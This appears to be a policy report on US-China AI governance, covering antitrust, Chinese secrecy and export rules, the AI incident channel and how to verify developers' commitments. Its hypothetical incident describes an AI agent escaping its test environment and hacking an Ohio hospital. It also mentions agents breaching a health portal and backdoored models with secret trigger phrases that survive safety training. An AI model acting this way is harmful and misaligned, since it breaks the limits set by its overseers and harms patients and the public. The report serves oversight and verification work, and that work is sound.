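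The details of an agreement would make a big difference:

- Warning each other about a dangerous flaw is fairly safe. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns.
- Writing a common safety test is also defensible, if the process is fair and each company decides for itself what to do with the result.
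- Promising not to release any model that fails the test is riskier, because the companies have given up part of that decision.
- Agreeing that everyone will wait six months, whatever the tests show, looks most like an ordinary limit on output.

Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would sue, although its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. They can also lobby together for a law that imposes the delay, since US antitrust law largely protects joint petitions to the government. Congress could also pass an exemption.

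China's Anti-Monopoly Law is more explicit. Article 17 prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or to restrict the development of new technology or products, and an agreement to pause AI development would fit that description. Article 20 allows exemptions for several purposes, including some in the public interest, but doesn't name AI safety. The companies would have to prove that their agreement qualified. Fines can reach 10% of a company's annual sales.

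A government order could protect a Chinese company even in an American court. US buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing export prices, and in 2013 won about $147 million. The makers argued that their government had required them to coordinate, and China's commerce ministry supported their argument. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for Chinese law. If Beijing ordered Alibaba and DeepSeek to delay their models, the companies might have a similar defence. OpenAI and Anthropic would have no such defence if they voluntarily agreed to a delay.

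### Chinese rules on data and secrets

A Chinese developer that wants to share safety information must check how the law classifies the data in it. The Data Security Law of 2021 gives the strictest protection to "core data", followed by "important data", which could harm national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. A company must pass a CAC security assessment before sending important data abroad. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat data as important only if officials have told them to or have published a notice covering that data.

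Chat logs may also contain personal information. A company can send this abroad after a security assessment, under a standard contract or with a certificate, depending on how much there is and how sensitive it is. Small amounts are mostly exempt. A short report with the users' details removed would normally avoid these requirements, but a full set of logs might not.

Three other rules are harder to avoid:

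1. **Foreign authorities.** Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If a Chinese model caused an incident in California, its developer could not simply hand its server records to the state's attorney general. It is less clear whether the ban covers CAISI, which doesn't enforce the law.
2. **Software flaws.** Under rules in force since September 2021, nobody in China may give details of an unpublished security flaw to a foreign organisation other than the maker of the product. If Z.ai's model finds a hole in a Google product, Z.ai can tell Google. It can't tell Anthropic, even to warn it what such models can now do.
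3. **State secrets.** Scientific and technical information can be a state secret. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could still cause harm if they leaked. The boundaries are vague, and a company that guesses wrong risks prosecution.

The secrecy rules probably lead companies to withhold more than the law requires. A sensible lawyer would worry about sharing test results that reveal weaknesses in a model used by a Chinese ministry, though the same model's results on a public set of chemistry questions should be much easier to share. Companies could ask for official approval, but officials have little to gain from granting it.

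### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The catalogue already restricted some recommendation algorithms, which Beijing added in 2020 when the US was trying to force a sale of TikTok. The proposal, Announcement 48, would extend these controls to the most advanced Chinese models.

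The announcement has two parts with different legal force. The additions to the catalogue are a draft, but exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the ministries published it. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists four situations that require registration:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
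- a change that puts the technology's owner or actual controller outside China
- anything else that MOFCOM later specifies

The exporter files details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected value, and must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. The requirement also covers exports already under way, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. ChinaTalk also sees the third trigger as a way to write the Manus case into export law.

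Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. By 5 December there was no public sign that the ministries had adopted it, so registration was still the only new duty. A final version could take months. The ministries adopted the previous revision, on battery technology, in July 2025, about six months after proposing it, and the one before took about a year.

### The three thresholds

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests. Core technology includes the model's weights, source code and architecture, as well as methods for training a model or running it faster.

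| Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations | None known. The largest had used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Global top 10 in a public ranking | Potentially many, depending on which rankings count |

The first threshold matches the one in California's SB 53. Chinese companies have too little computing power to reach it often, so the second matters more for now. A developer could avoid the second threshold by building a model with slightly fewer parameters.

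The third is much broader. According to ChinaTalk, the rankings can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, among other things. A developer could therefore need a licence because its model did well in a safety ranking. The draft doesn't name the organisations whose rankings count. If OpenRouter's usage figures counted, the seven Chinese models in its top ten in August would all have qualified.

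News accounts differ on whether these thresholds apply only to models trained on "important data". *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a restriction on models that both were trained on such data and have at least 2 trillion parameters. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) presents the two as separate grounds for restriction.

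The annex to the announcement supports the second reading. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains that training on important data has its own entry, with two exceptions. One applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several safety conditions. The other covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain. Neither exception removes a model from the entry that contains the three thresholds. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists the grounds separately.

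Unless an exemption applied, Moonshot would therefore need a licence for Kimi K3's core technology even if it had trained the model entirely on public web pages. A much smaller model could need a licence because of its training data alone. Models trained on core data, the most sensitive kind, would face an export ban.

### What happens to open weights

The draft would still largely allow open release. In its official answers to reporters, reprinted by IT Home (2026), MOFCOM distinguishes technology that is already public from technology that a company wants to make public. Weights that anyone can already download fall outside the controls. A company releasing new weights above a threshold would get an automatic licence, which MOFCOM says will let exports go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them.

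Even if licences are automatic, officials would learn about each major release, and they could later make approval slower or less automatic without writing a new law. Akin notes that the ministries haven't published all the details, so it is hard to say how much notice a company must give. The easier procedure also applies only to restricted technology, so a company couldn't use it to publish a prohibited system, such as an advanced tool that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection.

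It is less clear whether companies must now register open releases. A public licence lets people abroad use Chinese technology, which seems to fit the second trigger, and ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, nearly three weeks after registration began, so the new system evidently hasn't stopped open releases.

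Customers abroad could still use even a restricted model through an app, a website or an API, which lets software send questions to a model. This helps safety testing, because an American tester could question a Chinese model on a server in China without Beijing treating it as an export of the model. Copying the model to a foreign server would count as an export, although a company using its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

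MOFCOM also promises automatic licences for work on international standards and for joint research that uses foreign resources. A joint safety test might qualify as joint research, but the ministry hasn't said so. WAICO members would get extra help with exports for sharing technology and writing rules together. American partners can't count on this help because the US hasn't joined.

An export that doesn't qualify for these shortcuts would take much longer. Under China's existing rules, a company applies to provincial officials before signing a contract and again afterwards. The two stages can take 30 and 15 working days, or about nine weeks in total. That is tolerable for a planned research project but too long for an emergency. According to a 2025 legal guide on Mondaq, companies have rarely applied for licences under the current catalogue, partly because they find it hard to tell which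 technologies it covers.

### The distillation dispute

The two countries also disagree about technology that Chinese companies may have taken without permission. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

The most detailed public evidence came from Anthropic that February. The company said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Based on technical details of the accounts and their requests, it attributed roughly 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check these records. Even if the figures are right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much each model improved, and DeepSeek's share looks small for a campaign that is said to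 explain its success.

In talks with the US in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. They have a point, since American developers also use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The American objection is to distilling US companies' models without permission. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and breaking those terms could lead to a contract claim. It is unsettled how far laws on trade secrets or computer misuse would also apply.

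Washington and the Chinese labs also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The American view is hard to reconcile with the other work Chinese engineers have done to use computing power more efficiently, but neither side has published a test that could settle the question.

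Safety cooperation is harder because the information that helps a partner check a model can also help it copy one. Thousands of full answers from a biology test would show how a model reasons, and a competitor could train on them. Details of how Anthropic spots suspicious accounts would help another company protect its own model, but they would also help anyone trying to distill a model avoid detection. An American lab could instead describe the danger and the fix in a short warning and leave out the transcripts, but the partner would then have to take much of the warning on trust.

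The accusation could also lead Commerce to add some of the six companies to the Entity List. An American developer planning a three-year testing programme with Moonshot therefore has to consider that the programme might need a licence halfway through.

### Which laws apply to which acts

The table assumes that the companies act without special permission from either government. "Clear restrictions" include duties to get a licence or register first.

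| Act | Clear restrictions | Legal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results | **US:** a licence to send unpublished controlled software or technology to Z.ai, BAAI or another listed organisation. **China:** no sharing of state secrets, or of unpublished software flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker | When a detailed result becomes controlled technology, important data or a work secret |
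| Sharing weights | **US:** a licence to send closed weights to a listed organisation. **China:** registration before licensing the weights of a model on the draft list to a foreign partner | Whether an open release needs registration now, and how automatic the licences will be |
| Hosting foreign testers | **US:** a licence to show some controlled technology to Chinese citizens, or anything controlled to a listed organisation. **China:** no access to state secrets | Whether a joint test on US-controlled chips needs a licence, and whether Chinese officials would treat a tester's access to code as an export |
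| Reporting an incident | **US:** the Entity List limits on technical details. **China:** no data for foreign courts or law enforcement without approval, and limits on sending important or personal data abroad | Whether CAISI or California's emergency office counts as law enforcement, and what a company may tell a foreign competitor |
| Agreeing to delay a model | **US:** no unreasonable restraints of trade. **China:** no agreements between competitors to restrict new technology, unless an exemption applies | Whether safety would justify the delay in either country, and whether a government order would protect the companies |

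## What can talks between the two governments settle for companies?

Companies can't remove most of these legal obstacles themselves, but their governments could remove some by agreeing on what a company may share, how to test a model or which accidents to report. American and Chinese officials have held formal talks on AI since May 2024. The most useful result for companies is an agreement in principle to warn each other about AI incidents.

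### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

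The two governments disagreed more in the rest of their statements. American officials said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to US restrictions on Chinese AI, and it wanted the UN to be the main forum for global rules. In its account of a meeting that August, Beijing indicated that there would be another round of talks, but the Biden administration left office without holding one.

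In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written after the Beijing summit of May 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. The understanding requires nothing of AI developers, because they don't decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

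After the Beijing summit, China's foreign ministry said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). The US government issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society.

The two governments reached a clearer agreement in Washington in September, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had done preparatory work a few days earlier. They announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry continued to write "AI". Trump uses both terms for the same technology, so the difference in wording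 probably doesn't affect what they agreed.

Trump also set limits, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open [American AI] up" to China (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the accounts of that meeting vary a good deal:

- In the official Chinese version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. There is no mention of the incident channel or of military AI.
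- Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
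- Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would cover or when anyone would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes.

Trump's announcement set no requirements for developers, though its tone was a change from September, when he had rejected calls for safety rules. The military understanding doesn't help developers either. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about lethal autonomous warfare, and a company in that position couldn't rely on what two presidents said to each other in private.

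### Experts without authority

In a briefing, the Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem. Neither government has an institution that can test frontier models, weigh the security and economic consequences, negotiate abroad and get a decision from top leaders. In both countries, the people who know most about testing have little power over companies, and the officials with power can't evaluate a model. The Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

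CAISI is the clearest American example, since it has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government but no power over their release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing evaluations, though it still published its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July.

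Bessent has the president's confidence and leads the talks with China, but he has a small staff and his department has little experience with AI. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, tried to become the lead agency on frontier models, although its main work is defending networks. Trump replaced its director in November.

In China, the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, but its registration tests barely cover severe risks. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory know how to test for dangerous capabilities but can't order a company to do anything. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks, but it has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the army.

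The table shows who would have to act if the two governments agreed on something that affects companies.

| Task | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | Bessent, with the State Department | He Lifeng, with the foreign ministry |
| Test a model | CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) for cyberattack skills, and the Energy Department for nuclear risks | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
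| Investigate a break-in | The FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | The public security and state security ministries, with the national cyber emergency centre |
| Restrain a company | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The CAC for public services, MOFCOM for exports and the NDRC for some security cases |
| Overrule the agencies | The president | Xi, advised by senior leaders such as Cai Qi, who oversees the cyberspace system |

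Suppose negotiators agreed that no company should release a model that gives real help with making a pathogen. CAISI could measure how much a model helps but couldn't block its release. The CAC could block a chatbot in China, but it would need another institute to run the test, and it's doubtful that it has power over the release of open weights.

The US government can act against a dangerous model, but it has no settled rule connecting a test result to an order. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The National Security Agency has technical skill and political weight. The Commerce Department needed no new institution when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

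Either government could fix that at home without the other's consent, so the problem is easier to solve than mistrust, but fixing it would still take time. The Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one or two years to produce a mix of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures.

The briefing also attributes the collapse of the Geneva dialogue to the gap. Diplomats and White House staff ran that channel, and it didn't survive the change of president. A new administration might have dropped a channel run by technical experts too. But the US AI Safety Institute survived the same transition, though it was renamed CAISI and given a new mission, which is some evidence that technical bodies last longer.

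### One incident, step by step

Neither government has published rules for the incident channel or announced that it is working. A hypothetical case shows how much they still have to settle.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent. Without being told to, the agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into the appointment system of a hospital group in Ohio, copies patient records and locks staff out for a day.

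1. **The company discovers the break-in.** It is unclear whether China's four-hour reporting deadline applies when the damaged network is American. California's law wouldn't help, because no Chinese model has publicly reached its computing threshold. *No clear rule.*
2. **The hospital discovers it too.** US health privacy law gives the hospital up to 60 days to report a large theft of patient records to the federal health department. It would probably call the FBI much sooner, but it may not know that an AI agent was responsible. *There is a rule, but it doesn't cover the cause.*
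3. **A Chinese regulator passes the report on.** Suppose the company tells the CAC anyway. Nothing public requires the CAC to inform the officials who deal with Washington, and the security ministries may want to investigate first. *No rule.*
4. **Someone decides whether to warn the US.** The two governments have not said how serious an incident must be, who makes the decision or how quickly. *No rule.*
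5. **Someone in Washington receives the warning.** If it goes to Bessent's department, his staff have to find the right people at the FBI, CISA and the hospital. *No rule.*
6. **The company chooses what to withhold.** The channel has no list of facts that a warning must contain. Chinese rules on secrets and software flaws would also limit what the company could say. *No rule for the channel, and restrictive rules at home.*
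7. **The US asks questions.** American officials may want server logs, which the company can't give to foreign law enforcement without Beijing's approval. The company also has no promise that the US won't use its answers to prosecute it or add it to the Entity List. *No rule on follow-up or protection.*

The lack of protection at the end could make all the earlier steps useless. A company that expects to lose access to American technology if it confesses has a strong reason to stay quiet, especially if the hospital is likely to blame ordinary hackers.

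In a first warning, the company would only need to tell the hospital when the agent got in, which accounts and addresses it used, what it copied and whether it has stopped. The company could do this without handing over model weights or explaining how it trained the agent.

The case is different if an American company's agent breaks into a Shanghai hospital's computer systems. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents have already got into an Australian government health data portal. If the damage is serious enough, the hospital has to tell Chinese officials within hours. The American developer may have 15 days to report to California, if it has to report at all. California's emergency office can then choose whether to pass the report to the federal government.

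Beijing could therefore know about the attack for two weeks before any US official learned what caused it. During that time, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from an American company's systems and might well suspect an American intelligence agency. According to a text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, governments could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

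Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. He also expects a channel between the governments to need its own technical staff. To support such a channel, domestic rules would have to require a short first notice within hours and a fuller report later.

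Even good rules can't guarantee that one government will answer when the other calls. After the US shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What should count as an incident?

Analysts describe different triggers for the channel. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

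The Ohio break-in clearly meets Triolo's test. It meets Chan's only if a day without the appointment system did enough harm. If the agent had copied the records without locking anyone out, Chan's test would probably not cover the break-in, even though the same agent might do more damage next time. A harm test produces fewer reports, which would make it easier for two governments that distrust each other to accept. But it would leave out the near misses that developers could learn most from.

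Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is sensible, but the government receiving a warning often can't check which one it faces. A state that ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Sisson adds that anything affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly.

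Agreeing on a definition is probably the most useful thing the talks could do for companies in the near future. A company could build it into its monitoring and know in advance when to call its regulator. The two governments could agree on a definition without sharing technology or limiting their developers.

### Shared tests and permission to cooperate

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither government has published such practices since. If they did, Chinese and American developers could run similar tests and compare results without first negotiating a method themselves.

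The Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to gain such weapons. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss while Washington accuses Beijing of hacking American infrastructure and copying American models. But the planned incident channel is mostly useful for cyber incidents, so the governments may find it especially hard to exchange details about their most urgent subject.

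The two sides also disagree about access to models. Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, but people in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. The US has an advantage here because most leading Chinese models are open, while most leading American ones are closed. If the talks covered only test methods, both sides could take part on equal terms.

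The governments could also give companies permission to cooperate. The most practical way would be to publish a list of information that developers may exchange, such as test methods, warnings about failures and the fixes for them. Official approval would make Chinese companies much less afraid of breaking secrecy law. The US Commerce Department could license American companies to send technical information to Z.ai or other organisations on the Entity List.

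An agreement to delay models would need more than a statement by the two presidents, because such a statement doesn't exempt American companies from antitrust law. Trump has refused to slow down in any case, and he has ruled out opening American AI to China. Chip controls are not officially off the agenda, but the Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that competition between the two countries would continue.

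Trump's "joint guardrails" could in theory go further than shared information. If he means rules that developers must follow, each government will have to write and enforce them. The Asia Society thinks negotiators will need a way to hear from the labs, CAISI, CnAISDA and the Frontier Model Forum. Neither government has announced such an arrangement, so companies may learn of an agreement only after their governments have made it.

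### Hopeful and sceptical readings

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while competing. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua, considered the decision to resume official talks, after more than two years without any, significant. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America said a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point, according to ThePrint.

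Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He believes the US has a lead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University doubts that summits will substantively change US-China relations (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Chan considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

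Like the hopeful analysts, McGuire thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence, and none of those analysts predicts a treaty. McGuire disagrees with them mainly about whether a modest channel for dialogue would lead to anything larger.

The record so far supports the sceptics on that point. After the Geneva talks, the two governments held no second round for two years, and they never extended the Lima statement to other uses of AI. The incident channel still has a better chance than those efforts did, because both governments have now seen AI agents break into real systems, and each can want warnings from the other without trusting it on much else.

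### The Miami summit

The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit, on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). Trump says Xi will attend and meet him there, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

The summit itself is unlikely to produce safety rules. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists AI as one of the summit's three main subjects, but the emphasis is on innovation, and the agenda also promotes deregulation. The meeting between the two presidents matters more. They could use it to agree on what counts as an incident and to name an office in each capital to receive warnings. Neither step would require Trump to slow American developers down.

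The two governments may have little time for calm talks. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, and Democrats in the new Congress are expected to press for stricter chip controls. China's commerce ministry has already threatened to retaliate against the November restrictions.

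## How could outsiders check that a Chinese company keeps a commitment?

If Trump and Xi reach an agreement in Miami that applies to AI developers, each government will want to know whether the other country's companies comply. How hard this is to check depends mostly on what the companies have promised. Outsiders can visit a company's website to see whether it has published a safety plan, but they would need to look inside data centres to rule out a secret training run.

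### Evidence for four promises

| Promise | Evidence that the company kept it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | The plan itself, with a date and a saved copy of every version | The company may not follow it |
| Pass a test before release | A dated result for the exact version released, with the questions, settings and raw answers | The company may have trained the model on the test or left out worse results |
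| Withhold a dangerous model | The test result that led to the decision, and logs of everyone who has used the model since | The company may have copies that the logs don't cover |
| Limit training | Chip counts, power readings and training logs for every data centre the company uses | The company may have chips it hasn't declared |

A safety plan is more useful as evidence if the company writes it before it knows its results. Zhang and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice asks companies to include at least one level of capability that no current model has reached.

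Developers save many versions of a model during training, so a company could test a cautious version and release a different one. It can remove this suspicion by publishing, with the test result, a hash of the weights, which is a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the code, so people who download the model can confirm that it is the one the company tested.

Outsiders can learn very little about a model that a company withholds. If a model is never released, they can't tell whether the company held it back for safety, abandoned it because it was disappointing, or never built it. The public knew about Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 only because Z.ai announced it, and couldn't see who used the model during the delay.

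### What published weights reveal

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which makes the released models unusually easy to test. A tester with the weights can run a model thousands of times without the developer knowing. The tester can also remove the model's refusals to see what it can do, study its internals, or repeat a test years later on an identical copy. If CAISI and a Chinese institute disagree about a result, each can rerun the other's test on the same weights.

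Outsiders still can't tell from the weights what data the developer used or whether the company's app runs the same model. They also can't tell which stronger models the developer has kept back, or what its own staff do with them.

Outsiders can't tell from published weights whether a company obeyed a limit on training compute. Researchers estimate the operations in a training run as about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Outsiders can read *N* from the published files but have to trust the company about *D*. Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters per token, and its developer reports training it on 30 trillion tokens. That makes 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is under a limit of 10^25. If the developer really used 60 trillion tokens, the total was 1.44 × 10^25, which is over the limit.

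A developer could also train a model to behave well until a secret phrase appears in its input. Anthropic researchers built such models in 2024 and found that standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. A tester who doesn't know the phrase would probably miss it. Good test results on published weights are therefore strong evidence about a model's ordinary behaviour, but weaker evidence that its developer hasn't planted a trigger.

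The bigger problem is that a test after release can show that a company broke its promise only when it is too late to recall the weights. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating.

### Closed models

By contrast, outsiders without special access to leading American models such as Claude and GPT can only send questions and read the answers. The company can see those questions, block the account, or change the model without changing its name. Testers also can't easily tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

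Each company decides whether to give outsiders deeper access. CAISI's voluntary agreements with US developers give it more access than outsiders can get from a Chinese developer before the weights are public, but no outside laboratory can repeat CAISI's tests.

On the other hand, a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, whereas an order to withdraw Moonshot's Kimi K3 today would not stop downloaded copies from working.

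### Who would discover a broken promise?

| Source | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | Private assessors check data security, and the results go to the state | Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028 |
| State-linked testers | CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory | CAISI, under voluntary agreements |
| Journalists | Can expose companies when officials tolerate it | Strong legal protection, but they depend on leaks |
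| Whistleblowers | Some protection for reports to Chinese authorities, and serious risks in telling foreigners | California protects staff who work on the most severe risks |
| Courts | Rarely force a company to reveal internal records | Can order companies to hand over documents |

China relies heavily on state-backed standards and on outside assessors who report to officials. For example, under rules in force since 20 August 2026, companies that handle "important data" must carry out a data security assessment at least once a year, either themselves or through an outside firm (National Law Review, *China Newsletter*, 2026). The same outside firm can't do the annual assessment more than three years in a row. The company sends its report to the regulator within 20 working days, and the authorities can check its accuracy.

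China could use the same procedure for tests of dangerous capabilities, including the limit on how long one assessor can stay. But the CAC shares these reports with the telecoms, police and state security authorities, and the rules don't give foreign governments access. An American developer would have to trust Beijing to say whether a Chinese company had passed.

Chinese journalists sometimes get around this. In July 2024 the Beijing News, a newspaper under the city's party committee, reported that tanker trucks were hauling fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned in between, and the central government opened an investigation. A story that a leading AI lab had hidden a dangerous result would be riskier to publish, because officials might treat it as a security matter.

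Employees know the most about whether a company keeps its commitments. China's Cybersecurity Law requires authorities to keep the identity of people who report threats confidential, but an engineer who gave the same information to CAISI could face prosecution under China's secrecy or counter-espionage laws. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who handle critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for reports inside the company.

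American lawsuits can bring out internal records that a company would rather keep private. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, for example, produced sworn testimony from OpenAI's former chief scientist about the board's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman. Chinese civil procedure gives litigants much less power to demand documents from each other.

Monitors inside the companies, like the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in, would fill many of these gaps because they could see unreleased models, internal use and failed tests. Their value depends on who chooses them, who pays them, and what they are allowed to say in public.

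A Chinese lab probably could not admit American monitors without official approval, because the monitors would see technical information that might count as a state secret. The Chinese government would more readily accept monitors from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, but the US government would be less likely to believe them. One compromise is to have Chinese monitors check the lab and let foreigners inspect the monitors.

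### The dispute over Chinese audits

The United States and China have tried something similar with financial audits. Companies pay the accounting firms that audit them, so an auditor has a reason to be lenient. After the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges, including auditors based abroad. Its inspectors read each auditor's work papers, which record what the auditor checked, and judge whether the checks were good enough.

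China kept out inspectors from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), for most of two decades. In 2009 China's securities regulator restricted foreign access to audit documents on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The two countries signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a trial inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB decided that China wasn't allowing enough access.

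The secrecy objection was hard to negotiate over because it had no clear limits. Kyle Sullivan of the consultancy Crumpton Group told Axios that Chinese law was so broad that officials could treat anything as a state secret (*China, public markets and secrecy*, 2020). Alibaba said its auditors had always approved its accounts without reservation, but this didn't address who was checking the auditors.

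Congress then gave China a reason to settle. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, would ban US trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, had shares trading in the US. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that the Chinese authorities were preventing proper inspections.

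The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022, after many years of failed talks but only 20 months after the law passed. The Congressional Research Service is therefore probably right that the threat of delisting prompted the agreement.

The two governments described the deal differently. The Americans said they could choose any audit, see complete audit papers and interview staff directly. The Chinese regulator stressed that cooperation was mutual, and Beijing Review, a state magazine, explained that the papers would pass through the Chinese side. The law firm Davis Polk noted that Chinese officials would also "take part in and assist in" interviews. The accounts were compatible as long as the Chinese officials passed on everything and the people interviewed felt free to speak.

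### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB (2022) set three conditions for calling its access complete. It had to be able to choose firms and audits without consulting Beijing, see work papers with nothing removed, and question anyone involved in the audits. It then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks.

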